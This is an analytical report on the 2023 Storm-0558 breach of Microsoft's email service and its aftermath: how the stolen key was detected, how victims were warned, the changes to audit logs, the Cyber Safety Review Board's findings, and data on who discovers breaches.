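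The discovery gave Microsoft a nearly perfect way to identify Storm-0558's requests, which until then had looked like requests from the mailbox's owner. No Microsoft system signs a token for an organisation's account with a consumer key, so any request that carried such a token came from the attacker.

Revoking the key strengthened the test. Microsoft's identity system no longer signed anything with it, so no legitimate user could receive a new token with that signature, and anyone who still tried to use the key must have had the stolen copy. This probably helped most with personal accounts, where a consumer key's signature is not suspicious in itself. Storm-0558 kept experimenting with the revoked key for a while, and the failed requests helped Microsoft work out how far the group's access had reached.

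A trace that only the attacker leaves makes a search much more accurate. Suppose a vendor searches 10 million sign-ins, of which 1,000 are the attacker's. If a trace appears in all of the attacker's sign-ins but also in 0.1 percent of innocent ones, the search returns about 11,000 results, and only one in eleven is the attacker's. Someone must then check them all or warn thousands of people needlessly. If the trace never appears in innocent sign-ins, the search returns only the attacker's 1,000.

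CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) says that Microsoft also identified victims by looking for unexpected applications in the MailItemsAccessed data, much as State had done. That search can't have covered every victim, because few of them had the log. The Board concludes that only Microsoft could have identified most of the victims.

By the final count, the intrusion affected 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. Most of the account owners seem to have had links to those organisations, and at least 391 of the accounts were in the United States. Besides the US government bodies, the organisations included three think tanks, four foreign government entities and four educational institutions. Storm-0558 could have opened almost any mailbox on the service but evidently held back. Microsoft believes the group weighed what it wanted to read against the risk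 of detection, which fits the arithmetic in the previous section.

Microsoft believes it has the precise number of targeted individuals. With such a clean trace, that is credible for the period its logs covered, but less certain for any earlier period. Microsoft dates the first access to 15 May, 32 days before State's call. The Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, because the usual practice was to keep logs for only 30 days. However, the first of the servers that the group set up for its tokens also appeared on 15 May, which supports Microsoft's date. In the UK, Microsoft initially reported three affected accounts and found more victims later.

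One small episode suggests that Microsoft could detect the attack well once it knew the pattern. CISA recreated the attack in a test tenant on Microsoft's service and, as far as the Board's account shows, emailed nobody about it beforehand. When CISA then contacted Microsoft about its work, Microsoft confirmed that it had already observed the simulated attack.

### Who heard, and when

Microsoft began to warn victims before it understood the attack.

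| Date in 2023 | Event | Days after State's call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | Microsoft tells a UK organisation that it is a victim | 3 |
| 23 June | Microsoft tells the Commerce Department | 7 |
| 26 June | Microsoft discovers the use of the stolen key | 10 |
| 4 July | Notices to individuals begin, on or about this date | 18 |
| 10 July | The FBI receives a list of affected accounts | 24 |
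| 11 July | Microsoft makes the intrusion public | 25 |
| 25 July | The FBI has identified nearly all the owners | 39 |

The sources give different dates for when the group lost its access. The Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before the date it gives for the discovery. Microsoft's technical analysis gives a more plausible sequence, in which the company blocked the key for organisations' webmail on 27 June, finished replacing it on 29 June and blocked it for affected consumer accounts on 3 July. If that is right, Commerce learned of the intrusion while the key still worked.

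Microsoft warned individuals later, through text messages, nation-state notifications, emails to recovery addresses and pop-up messages in an authenticator app. Many of them did not take in the warning. Some victims told the FBI that they had ignored the messages as possible spam, and others did not know that anyone had read their email.

Representative Don Bacon, who sat on the House Armed Services Committee and belonged to the Taiwan caucus, received an email that prompted him to change his password. He thought it looked strange, so he did what security trainers recommend and changed the password directly instead of following the email's instructions. A new password would not have kept the hackers out, because a forged token works without one. He learned that they had been in his personal mailbox only when the FBI contacted him a month later. At some point Microsoft sent a second email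 that described the intrusion.

In the UK, Microsoft sent notifications to 63 high-profile people between 4 and 14 July. The NCSC worried that some would ignore them, even though the incident was by then in the news. It individually briefed the people in the most sensitive positions and asked them what their mailboxes might have contained. It first had to identify the victims, which it told the Board was difficult and slow.

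The difficulty was partly legal, because the law and Microsoft's customer contracts limited what the company could tell a government about victims who had not consented. Some of the personal accounts belonged to government employees. Microsoft knew who they were but at first could not name them to their employer, and it suggested that the US government obtain a warrant. Agencies that wanted to help their own staff therefore had to wait.

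The FBI had first planned to notify fewer people, starting with officials who held the most sensitive information. After hearing how many people had dismissed Microsoft's messages, it decided to notify every account owner it could identify, through its field offices and other agencies. The Board later proposed an "amber alert"-style warning on victims' phones for cases like this.

These failures undercut Microsoft's public reassurance. On 11 July Microsoft (2023) told readers that if it had not contacted them, its investigations indicated that they were unaffected. That may have been accurate about whom it had contacted, but someone who had deleted the message as spam would have wrongly concluded that they were unaffected. A companion post, Microsoft's *Mitigation for China-based threat actor activity*, said that the company had been notifying affected customers before going public. Microsoft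 had told Commerce about the breach, but according to the Board it did not tell the department that it was about to name it publicly as a victim.

### Why victims could not check what Microsoft told them

An organisation that receives such a warning wants to know when the intruder got in, which mailboxes they opened and what they read. The State Department could investigate this in its own logs, but the Commerce Department could not. The State Department later said that the group had downloaded about 60,000 of its emails.

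Commerce had no G5 licence, so the MailItemsAccessed log had not been recording access to its mailboxes. Microsoft switched the log on after the warning, which let Commerce watch for the intruder's return. But this could not recover entries for earlier access, so Commerce had little record of the intrusion itself.

Microsoft had some information about the earlier period. It told Commerce that part of its information came from other logs, which its internal teams use to monitor hackers. Commerce asked for those logs so it could make its own assessment and check whether its subordinate bureaus were affected. Microsoft gave Commerce parts of the audit logs, along with internet addresses to search for. The Board found that this incomplete set prevented a full assessment.

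The gap in logging mattered because Microsoft's first account was wrong. Microsoft said the group had taken data from the Commerce Department on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed access as early as 6 June. An investigator who trusted the first date would have missed at least 15 days of the intrusion. In the UK, no victim had the enhanced logs, so the NCSC could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

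A victim in this position depends on the vendor for both the warning and nearly all the evidence behind it. In this case the hackers had stolen Microsoft's own key, so Microsoft had a stake in how serious the incident looked. Nothing in the Board's review suggests that Microsoft hid victims, but Commerce had no way to tell whether it had.

### What changed in the logs

On 19 July 2023, eight days after the public disclosure, Microsoft promised in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* to add detailed email-access logs and more than 30 other types of record to its standard audit product at no extra cost. It also said it would extend the default retention period for standard customers' logs from 90 to 180 days. CISA's director said that her agency had been working with Microsoft for over a year, so the talks behind these changes began before the scandal. The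 intrusion had shown that Microsoft was charging extra for the one log known to reveal it, which must have sped up the changes.

In October 2023 Microsoft named MailItemsAccessed among the logs it was moving to the standard product. According to CISA, by February 2024 Microsoft was making the expanded logs available to every US federal agency that used its audit product, whatever the licence. Sources give different dates for other customers. CISA's playbook says the worldwide rollout finished in June 2024, but Microsoft's *MC711333*, a January 2024 notice to administrators, scheduled the standard release to run until mid-September.

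The change reaches most larger organisations but has gaps. Administrators who had altered a mailbox's default audit settings might have to add the new records by hand. In January 2025 several of Microsoft's business licences for smaller customers still came with auditing switched off, though CISA expected that to change. Premium customers also still get longer logs, which go back a year by default and up to ten years if they pay extra. The standard 180 days would cover Mandiant's median espionage intrusion of 122 days, but not those that last over a year.

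State relied on its analysts as well as the log. They knew which applications were supposed to access its mailboxes, and they checked an alert that had been wrong before. CISA's playbook includes worked searches to help other organisations use the new records, but no alert thresholds, because these depend on what is normal in each organisation. For a firm like Norvik, whose two technicians couldn't keep up with forty alerts a week, the records would probably be most useful after a warning, when the firm could look up what the intruder had read without relying on the vendor's word.

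### The Board's findings and Microsoft's reply

Nobody has established how Storm-0558 got the key, but the best clue is an earlier break-in. Microsoft believes the group compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a telecommunications software company, before Microsoft bought the company in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network. Between April and August 2021, the group used the engineer's access to enter the network and look for documents about identity systems.

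In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers could have obtained the key. According to Microsoft, a signing system had crashed in April 2021, and the automatic snapshot of the crash had wrongly included the key. Staff had moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the hackers could reach it through the engineer's account. Microsoft called this the most probable explanation but admitted that it no longer had logs that would show the theft. It then failed to find any snapshot that contained the key. It told the Board so in November, but corrected its public explanation only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

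Microsoft still regards some version of this as its leading hypothesis. CISA's playbook dates the theft to late 2021, but the Board, which questioned Microsoft at length, concluded that the company did not know how or when it happened. If the 2021 date is right, Microsoft missed the theft for about two years. Its ability to see activity across customers did not help during that time, because the first evidence was inside Microsoft and the company had not kept the logs.

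The Board judged that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Its reasons included Microsoft's failure to detect the theft of a key the Board compared to the crown jewels, the slow correction, and the lack of safeguards that other large cloud companies had. The Board also pointed to a later break-in, disclosed in January 2024, in which Russian state hackers read senior Microsoft staff's email. It did not investigate that case, so the break-in supports the verdict less strongly than the Exchange Online findings do. The Board asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to take charge of security reform, and to consider putting new features aside until they had made substantial progress.

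Microsoft did not dispute the verdict. It told ITPro that recent events had shown the need for "a new culture of engineering security" in its own networks (*Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*). In May 2024 it announced that it was expanding the Secure Future Initiative, a security programme it had begun the previous November (Bell, 2024, *Security above all else*). The company also said it would tie part of its leaders' pay to the programme's goals, TechTarget reported.

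Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, appeared before a committee of the House of Representatives that June. In his written testimony, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), he accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised. He said that 16 of its 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft and that the company was acting on all of them, and he listed 18 further security objectives that Microsoft had set itself. According to Lincoln Daily News' *US lawmakers grill Microsoft president over China ties, hacks* (2024), the committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, criticised Microsoft at the hearing for leaving the State Department to find the hack. Microsoft had already reported some improvements to its detection in July 2023, including closer monitoring of the systems that handle its signing keys and more automatic alerts. It told the Board that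 it was still refining these measures.

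## How are targets warned, and do they act?

Vendors warn customers through banners, emails, pop-ups and phone calls, and the channel affects who sees the warning and whether they believe it. Some of the people whose mail Storm-0558 read in 2023 dismissed Microsoft's warnings as possible spam.

### How warnings arrive

Google has made its warnings harder to miss. The first ones were lines of text across the top of the recipient's Gmail page, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Warns Users of Recent State-sponsored Attacks*. Help Net Security's *New alerts for Gmail users targeted by state-sponsored attackers* describes a later, full-page version that urges the recipient to set up two-factor authentication and a security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. When an organisation pays Google for its email, Google also notifies the administrators about targeted accounts, according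 to its *Countering threats from Iran* (2021). Administrators can then check whether the attacker tried other accounts.

People can see a banner without clicking a link in an email, but those who read their mail in a separate program may rarely open the page where it appears. An intruder already in the account can also see the banner.

Microsoft puts more work into its nation-state notifications than into other warnings. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that in 2023 a dedicated Microsoft team notified each affected person individually, while other victims with personal accounts got emails or automated messages.

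Microsoft also phones people. After the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, its staff called customers whose systems Nobelium had entered, because the hackers might have been reading those customers' email. Security professionals had long told customers that they would never get such a call and should distrust anyone who made one. In some cases the callers had to find creative ways to prove they worked for Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *Behind the unprecedented effort to protect customers against the NOBELIUM nation-state attack*. The company doesn't say how they did this or how many customers hung up.

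Customers find a warning call easier to believe when they know the caller. Vendors have found that salespeople can effectively warn the large customers they deal with, according to *Improving Private Sector Cyber Victim Notification and Support* (Knake, 2025), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Smaller businesses often buy through a web form or a reseller, so they have no such contact. A firm of Norvik's size might well have none either, and it would also find it harder than a large company to investigate alone.

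### What recipients learn

Google alerts administrators when it believes government-backed attackers are trying to get into a user's account. On its help page *Government-backed attack alerts*, it warns them that an alert may be a false alarm. The signs include emails with harmful attachments and links to fake sign-in pages, but Google won't reveal which one it saw, because the attackers would "take note and change their tactics". It advises administrators to reset the password of any account with suspicious activity and turn on a second sign-in step. Google (2017) told users that it also never indicates which government it suspects.

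Microsoft has given organisations more information. In 2023 every nation-state notification it sent to an organisation identified Storm-0558 and its link to China. Knowing which government is responsible helps a victim work out what the intruder wanted, because otherwise it has to consider everything that any government might want. At the State Department, staff realised that the targeted people were all supporting the Secretary of State's coming trip to Beijing, which helped them narrow their investigation.

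Microsoft (2019) told a House committee that it sends these notices to customers attacked by hacking groups that its threat intelligence team tracks. A customer attacked by a group the team has not yet recognised would presumably get an ordinary security alert, however serious the attack.

### Why Google sends warnings in batches

Google often delays its warnings and sends them to many at-risk users at once to stop attackers from learning how it detects them. Suppose a group sends 20 different phishing emails in a month and can see when a target gets a warning, perhaps because it is already reading that person's mail. A warning minutes after the seventh email would let the group work out which email Google had detected, while a batch of warnings at the end of the month would not.

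Batching delays warnings. Google doesn't publish the interval, but if it sent one batch a month, the average target would wait about two weeks. That wait does little harm when Google has already blocked the phishing email, as it often has. It would be far more serious if the attacker had got in, since a group like Storm-0940 can gain privileged access within hours. Google says it "often" sends warnings in batches, so it may send urgent ones sooner, but it doesn't say whether it does.

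Sending warnings in batches can also make it look as if a sudden attack is under way when it isn't. In the case SecurityWeek reported, journalists, academics and activists received warnings over a few days, and many of them announced it on Twitter. Google had to explain that a warning doesn't necessarily mean a widespread attack is under way. Hearing about each other's warnings did help the recipients, since a message is easier to trust when dozens of colleagues have received it too.

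### How many warnings vendors send

The best public figures are now at least five years old. Microsoft's *New cyberthreats require new ways to protect democracy* (2019) reported that the company had notified nearly 10,000 customers in a year, with 84 percent of the attacks aimed at enterprise customers and 16 percent at personal email accounts. Microsoft had also sent 781 notifications through AccountGuard, a free warning service for political campaigns, parties and democracy groups that was less than a year old. Google's yearly figures come mainly from Gidwani's *Identifying vulnerabilities and protecting you from phishing* (2020) and Google's 2021 post on Iran. IBTimes UK's *Google alerts users of 4,000 state sponsored cyberattacks per month* gives an earlier figure, and Google's *Updates about government-backed hacking and disinformation* (2020) gives one for a single month.

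| Period | Company | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2016 | Google | More than 4,000 a month |
| 2018 | Google | About 53,000 (calculated from the 2019 figure) |
| Year to July 2019 | Microsoft | Nearly 10,000 customers |
| 2019 | Google | Almost 40,000 |
| April 2020 | Google | 1,755 |
| January to October 2021 | Google | Over 50,000 |
| Three years to October 2021 | Microsoft | Over 20,500 notifications |

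These numbers are a poor measure of how dangerous state hackers were in a given year. Google said the number fell by nearly 25 percent in 2019 partly because its improved protections had made attackers slower and more deliberate. It attributed the 2021 rise largely to one unusually large campaign by the Russian group APT28, which it had blocked. Google may be right about both, but it presented both the fall and the rise as evidence that its defences worked. Microsoft's totals also depend heavily on single groups. In 2021, Microsoft reported that Nobelium's interest in Ukraine had raised the number of affected customers there from 6 in one year to more than 1,200 in the next.

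Microsoft's three-year total averages about 6,800 a year, well below the figure for the year to July 2019. The drop might not be real, because the company may have counted customers in one case and notices in the other. One warning also doesn't always mean one attack. Of the accounts Google warned in 2019, attackers targeted one in five more than once.

Neither company appears to have published a yearly total since 2021, and more recent figures cover particular campaigns. In December 2025, for example, Google said several hundred accounts had been targeted with Predator, a commercial spyware product (Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted* (2025)). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies now send more warnings than they did five years ago.

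### Attention, trust and action

Knake's report divides the problem into three steps: the victim has to notice the warning, believe it and act on it. The report draws on a working group that included staff from Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business and Oracle. Microsoft also paid for the research. Knake writes that the judgements are the author's own.

Microsoft's emails about the Midnight Blizzard breach show how a warning can fail at the first two steps. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's later name for Nobelium. In the break-in that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, the group also stole Microsoft's correspondence with some customers, and Microsoft emailed those customers that summer.

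Microsoft sent the emails to the administrators of each customer's tenant. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work at Microsoft, pointed out that administrator accounts are supposed to be emergency accounts without email, and that spam filters could catch the messages anyway (Raywood, in *Microsoft Criticised for Dodgy Midnight Blizzard Hack Notifications*). BornCity's *Midnight Blizzard hack* also notes that these accounts should not have mailboxes, so customers who had followed good security practice were the least likely to see the warning. Beaumont also said Microsoft had not told organisations through their account managers, and advised administrators to search their mail back to June.

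Those who did find the email had good reason to doubt it. It asked for the customer's tenant ID and linked to a web page that looked unfinished. One consultant said that every client who received it was worried about phishing. *Microsoft slammed for sending out hack email warnings* reports that people ran the link through a checking service more than a hundred times. The portal behind the link let customers see which of their emails the hackers had stolen, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Alerts More Customers to Email Theft in Expanding Midnight Blizzard Hack*. Few warnings contain that much detail, but customers had to trust the link to see it.

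Targets who doubt a warning usually trust the company but suspect that the message is fake. In a survey that Knake cites, 58 percent of Americans trusted Microsoft and 65 percent trusted Google. But criminals constantly send convincing fake security warnings, and even a genuine sender's address doesn't prove that a message is legitimate. For several months before May 2026, scammers sent phishing emails from a real address that Microsoft normally uses for sign-in codes and account notices, according to PCWorld's *Scammers are sending phishing emails from a real Microsoft address* (2026). Abnormal AI, an email security company, has also described a campaign in which attackers got scam text into real Microsoft system notifications.

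Apple makes its warnings easier to verify than most companies do. When it finds evidence that someone has targeted an iPhone user with mercenary spyware, it emails and messages the user and puts a notice on their account page. A recipient who doubts the warning can ignore any links, type in Apple's address and sign in to see whether the notice is there. In April 2024 Apple warned people in 92 countries this way.

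The working group agreed that even people who believe a warning often don't act, because they don't know what the intruder got into or how to secure their accounts. Apple directs the people it warns to Access Now, a non-profit whose security helpline received 4,337 requests in 2024. Apple gave Access Now $525,000 in the first nine months of that year, including $250,000 for the helpline. The helpline serves activists, journalists and human rights defenders, but it turns away people affiliated with current holders of political office, so a member of Congress in Don Bacon's position would have to find help elsewhere.

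Losses at each step compound. If 70 percent of recipients notice a warning, 60 percent of those believe it and half of those act, only 21 percent of all recipients act. These percentages are hypothetical because nobody seems to have published real ones for nation-state notifications.

### What studies have measured

Microsoft and Google could measure part of how targets respond, since they can see whether the owner of a warned account changes the password or turns on two-factor authentication within a week. Google said in 2016 that warned users often upgrade their security, according to IBTimes UK, but "often" could mean a third of them or nearly all. Gidwani wrote in 2020 that Google had yet to see anyone successfully phished while enrolled in its Advanced Protection Program, a set of stricter sign-in rules for people at high risk. If that record has held, the share of warned users who enrol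 would be especially useful to know.

Researchers have a good deal of evidence about a related kind of message, the vulnerability notice. They scan the internet for insecure systems, tell the owners, and scan again later to see who has fixed the problem.

*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) concludes that a single email warning, without follow-up or an official body behind it, had no measurable effect. In March 2026, researchers scanned the systems of 129 French maritime organisations and emailed a report to 43 of them. When they scanned again in November, the organisations that got a report had fixed 23 of 44 serious problems (52 percent), and the others had fixed 19 of 35 (54 percent).

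The samples are too small to show that such emails are useless. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for their effect runs from 24 percentage points worse to 20 points better, so the reports could have helped substantially without the study detecting it. Researchers need a comparison group because organisations in the study that received no report still fixed about half of their serious problems over eight months.

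Older campaigns had lower totals. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) lists one from 2018 in which researchers sent 103,819 emails about 20,602 websites. The owners fixed 17 percent of one type of problem and 24 percent of another. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) reports that earlier studies usually found that notified owners fixed more than a control group did, so the French result may not be typical. It also reports that recipients often suspected a scam, and that some contacted the sender to check before acting.

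How a warning is sent makes a considerable difference to whether recipients act on it. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports an experiment in which 39.3 to 64.3 percent of operators fixed the problem, depending on the type of notice. Letters did almost 20 percentage points better than emails, partly because more of them arrived, but they also did better among recipients who reacted to the message at all. Vendors often have a billing address for their business customers, so they could send letters too. But a letter takes days, so it would suit a follow-up better than a first warning about an intruder who is still inside.

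Cutting off the customer's connection works better still. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes how Cetin and colleagues worked with an internet provider to warn customers whose household devices were infected with Mirai, a type of malware. Emails alone had no observable effect, but many customers cleaned their devices when the provider quarantined their connections until they did. The paper also cites a survey of 17 people with infected devices, only four of whom completed every step of the clean-up. The survey is tiny, but it supports the working group's point that willing people may lack the skills.

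Some recipients understand the notice but think acting on it is somebody else's job. In *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed web hosting companies about how they handle vulnerability notices. The companies often took little action because they regarded problems in a website as its owner's responsibility, and they blamed the owners for neglect. Microsoft's warning could likewise go unaddressed if a firm like Norvik and an outside company managing its computers each assumed the other was dealing with it.

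Customers probably take a nation-state notification more seriously than a vulnerability notice from an unknown researcher, because it comes from a company they already pay and concerns a real attacker. But it may be harder to act on. A vulnerability notice usually names one thing to fix, while a company with state hackers in its network may need weeks of expert investigation. Recipients probably often change a password after a warning, but carry out a full investigation much less often.

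### An "amber alert" for hacking victims

The Cyber Safety Review Board made three recommendations about warnings in its 2024 review. It wanted cloud companies, phone makers and the US government to develop an "amber alert"-style message that would appear as a system alert on a victim's phone, so that nobody would mistake it for a phishing email. It asked cloud companies to identify incidents that threaten national security, check that each victim has received the notice, and explain what to do next. It also wanted ways for victims to get help from the right government agencies and share their findings with each other.

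Real Amber Alerts, which tell Americans about abducted children, go to every phone in an area without identifying the recipients. That system can't deliver a hacking alert, which has to reach one person privately. Knake therefore outlines a separate system, run by a non-profit organisation that would also decide which companies may send alerts.

Knake would build the system on Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination, a standard that sign-in services already use to tell each other that an account may be compromised. It uses the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework. An extension would let companies pass the warning on to the account's owner. Large consumer companies would send alerts and display other companies' alerts, so a warning about a compromised email account could appear in the Netflix app. Incident responders and insurers could send alerts on behalf of smaller clients.

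The difficult part is finding the right phone without building a database of everyone's accounts. Suppose Microsoft learns that someone has broken into the Norvik engineer's mailbox, and the engineer has an iPhone. Microsoft would compute a hash of the engineer's phone number, a short fingerprint like the one investigators made of the intruder's program. Apple would do the same for its own customers' numbers. The fingerprints would go into a "data clean room", a protected system that compares them without showing either company the other's list. If two fingerprints matched, Apple would display the alert.

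The matching has to be almost perfect, because an alert sent to the wrong person reveals that someone else was targeted, which is itself a privacy incident. Hashes match only when the original details are identical. If Microsoft had only the engineer's work address and the phone was registered to a personal one, it would find no match. The system would therefore miss some targets, and companies would still need other ways to warn them.

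Knake estimates that the founding companies should commit at least $10 million. Members would then pay fees based on their size and industry, not on how many alerts they sent. That seems sensible, since a charge per alert would give companies a reason to warn fewer people.

The plan needs competitors to cooperate closely enough to raise antitrust concerns, and phone makers to display hacking warnings from other companies. These are bigger obstacles than the ten million dollars, which is a small sum for companies of this size. The original Amber Alert began in 1996 as a local arrangement between radio stations and police, and it grew only after Congress gave it a legal basis and funding in 2003. No such law exists for hacking victims. One member of the working group said the problem "isn't on my top fifty list" of things to solve in cyberspace, and another said it wasn't serious enough for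 their company to invest in a solution (Knake (2025), in *A Roadmap for Improving Cyber Victim Notification*).

It is also unclear whether people would believe the alerts. Knake found no data showing that people trust system messages on their phones more than other warnings. The US agency that runs the emergency alert system has had to publish a page denying that its test sounds activate nanoparticles in vaccines. Even if a system got 95 percent of recipients to notice a warning and 95 percent of those to believe it, the believers would be no more likely to act. If half of them acted, as in the earlier example, 45 percent of recipients would act, up from 21 percent in that example.

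Knake argues that the system would be worth building only if it covered ordinary account break-ins as well as the rare, high-impact cases the Board had in mind. Joyce (2025), in *Cyber Victim Notification Working Group*, agrees that companies are unlikely to adopt it otherwise. His agreement carries more weight because he took part in the working group and had also sat on the Board that proposed the system. Microsoft had an interest in the conclusion that the industry can start with modest, voluntary changes, since its own failed warnings had prompted the Board's proposal. But the technical objections are easy to check, and Joyce had no obvious reason to play down the proposal.

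In the August 2025 article accompanying the report, Knake did not expect the companies to go ahead with the system, but did not rule out that a few more major incidents would change their minds. It is unclear whether anyone has started work on it since. The Board can't press the companies, because the 2024 review was its last report.

### What vendors could do sooner

Knake thinks that persistence through existing channels would be enough in high-impact cases. A vendor would email, text and call the victim, each time asking them to sign in at the usual address instead of sending a link. If that failed, it could force a password reset, so the victim would have to visit the sign-in page and would see the warning there. A text saying that an account has stopped working is also easier to believe when the recipient can confirm it by trying to sign in.

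The quarantine experiment suggests that this would work, although it involved infected household devices, which are very different from diplomats' mailboxes. The approach would be harder to use across a whole organisation, because locking every employee out could stop the business and a sudden reset would alert an intruder. At a company, it is usually better to call a named person first and do the reset once the defenders are ready.

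Vendors need to know whom to contact. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs an Early Warning service in which organisations register their internet addresses, domain names and a contact for security events. Knake recommends something similar in the United States, with cyber insurers enrolling their customers. Registration is voluntary, so only a small minority of potential victims will register, probably those who already take security seriously.

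Vendors need some care in choosing who helps the victims of state hackers. Many of the large vendors' customers live abroad, and the government behind an intrusion may be the victim's own. If a vendor asked that government to pass on a warning, the hackers would learn that they had been found. The Board's proposal to connect victims with government agencies therefore suits a US official much better than a dissident, who would be safer getting help from a group such as Access Now.

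Knake also wants vendors to tell victims more about what happened. Companies fear that details will expose their methods, but the report argues that they probably overstate the danger, as the US government did for years. Google still has good reason to withhold the exact sign that triggered a warning, but less reason to withhold facts the intruder already knows, such as which account they entered and when, provided the vendor sends them through a channel the intruder can't read. If Norvik had received a call naming the engineer's account and the sign-in of 4 March, its two technicians would have had a good reason to open the alert of 11 March.

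## How many breaches come to light through outside warnings?

Norvik received no call, and its own technician found the intruder after 69 days. Mandiant records whether each of its clients first learned of an intrusion from their own staff or tools, from an outsider, or from the attacker, usually in a ransom note. Kutscher reports that in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 52 percent of organisations found the evidence themselves, outsiders told 34 percent, and attackers told 14 percent. The year before, the figures were 43, 43 and 14 percent, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025).

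A discovery counts as an external notification when an outsider other than the attacker tells the victim about the breach. A ransom note shows only that the attacker wanted money, so it makes sense to leave those cases out when comparing victims with outsiders. Without them, outsiders made 40 percent of the discoveries in 2025 (34 / (34 + 52)), down from 50 percent in 2024.

| Who revealed the intrusion | 2024, all cases | 2025, all cases | 2025, ransomware | 2025, other cases |
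| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victim's own staff or tools | 43% | 52% | 41% | 53% |
| Outsider | 43% | 34% | 15% | 37% |
| Attacker | 14% | 14% | 44% | 10% |
| Outsider, leaving out attacker-announced cases | 50% | 40% | 27% | 41% |

Ransomware doesn't explain the drop. Outsiders reveal relatively few ransomware attacks, so their share should have risen when ransomware fell from 21 to 13 percent of Mandiant's cases. Removing ransomware cases from the 2024 totals raises the outsiders' share to about 49 percent, compared with 37 percent in 2025.

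### Did victims get better at finding intruders?

Kutscher takes the rise in internal discovery as a sign that organisations can see more of what happens on their own networks. Mandiant's earlier figures support this only weakly. They go back to 2011, but most of them combine warnings from outsiders with notices from the attackers themselves, such as ransom notes. The third column below therefore overstates external notification, probably by more in recent years because ransom notes have become common.

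| Year of investigation | Victim found it | Outsider or attacker told the victim | Median dwell time, all cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 6% | 94% | 416 days |
| 2014 | 31% | 69% | 205 days |
| 2017 | 62% | 38% | 101 days |
| 2020 | 59% | 41% | 24 days |
| 2022 | 37% | 63% | 16 days |
| 2024 | 43% | 57% | 11 days |
| 2025 | 52% | 48% | 14 days |

Victims clearly found a far larger share of intrusions themselves in 2017 than in 2011, but that share has not steadily risen or fallen since. In 2025 it was ten points below its 2017 level, although the median dwell time had fallen from 101 days to 14. Victims may well have become much better at finding intruders in those years. Their share can fall even as they improve, if outsiders improve faster or more attackers reveal themselves by sending ransom notes.

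The number of cases helps in judging changes from year to year, but Mandiant publishes its hours of investigation instead. The number can be worked out from its percentages, which it rounds to one decimal place. Its 2025 breakdowns by industry and by dwell time both fit whole numbers of cases if the total was 412, of which 54 involved ransomware. The 2024 percentages fit a total of 443. Outsiders therefore alerted roughly 190 clients to breaches in 2024 and 140 in 2025.

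The true margin of error for the nine-point fall must be wider than a simple calculation gives, because the cases aren't independent. Treating them as independent random draws gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.5 to 15.5 points, which would make chance alone an unlikely explanation. But Kutscher describes a group, UNC6395, that stole sign-in tokens from one software provider and used them to enter the systems of many of its clients. If a provider in that position warns its clients, one discovery adds many external notifications to that year's total.

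Mandiant's mix of clients also changes from year to year. High-tech companies made up 10.6 percent of its cases in 2024 (Kutscher 2025, *M-Trends 2025*) and 17 percent in 2025. Such companies probably have better security teams than most. But even if they were 30 points more likely than other clients to find their own intruders, this shift would add only about two points to the overall share of breaches that clients find themselves. Some real improvement in 2025 seems likely, but one year is too short to establish a trend.

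### Who the outsiders are

Mandiant's "external entity" category covers law enforcement, national computer emergency teams, cybersecurity companies and industry partners. Mandiant does not break the category down further, so it is unknown how much of the 34 percent came from warnings by vendors such as Microsoft and Google.

The figure also doesn't measure how many warnings vendors send. Microsoft sent an average of about 6,800 nation-state notifications a year up to October 2021, most of which seem to concern failed attempts. By comparison, roughly 140 Mandiant clients heard from any outsider in 2025. Few of the notified Microsoft customers who do have an intruder will hire Mandiant.

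Vendors also contribute to the 52 percent. Mandiant counts a discovery as internal when an organisation's own security equipment raises the alert, even if another company made the equipment and wrote its detection rules. Norvik would count as an internal discovery because its technician found the old alert, although the alert came from the vendor's sensor.

Mandiant counts each victim separately, so its figures don't show when one victim's discovery leads to others. In the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion, the State Department would count as an internal discovery and most of the other 21 organisations as external notifications. Counted this way, that campaign alone would make it look as if victims almost never find their own intruders, even though the State Department's discovery led to all the others.

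### Which breaches the figures leave out

Mandiant sees only the victims that hire it. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), which introduces a yearly study of breaches, says that a vendor can speak with authority about the cases it investigated itself. Verizon tries to get a wider view by combining data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and investigation firms.

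The outsiders' share in Mandiant's data could be too high or too low, depending on which victims hire the company. Organisations that find an intruder themselves may be better staffed to deal with it than those warned by the police, and so less likely to hire Mandiant. Suppose that, excluding breaches revealed by the attackers, victims discover 700 breaches themselves and outsiders reveal 300, so the true share is 30 percent. If Mandiant is hired by 10 percent of the victims that discovered the breach themselves and 25 percent of those that were warned, it sees 70 internal discoveries and 75 external notifications, and the outsiders' share in its data is about 52 percent.

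Ignored warnings have the opposite effect, because a customer who deletes a vendor's email as spam doesn't then pay for an investigation. If only 5 percent of the warned victims in the example hired Mandiant, it would see 15 external notifications and the same 70 internal discoveries, so the external share would appear to be 18 percent. Nobody can correct Mandiant's figures for this without knowing how many victims of each kind call the company.

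The figures also exclude breaches that nobody ever discovers. If half of all breaches stay hidden, outsiders reveal 17 of every 100 rather than 34. Espionage probably makes up a larger share of the hidden breaches than of the known ones.

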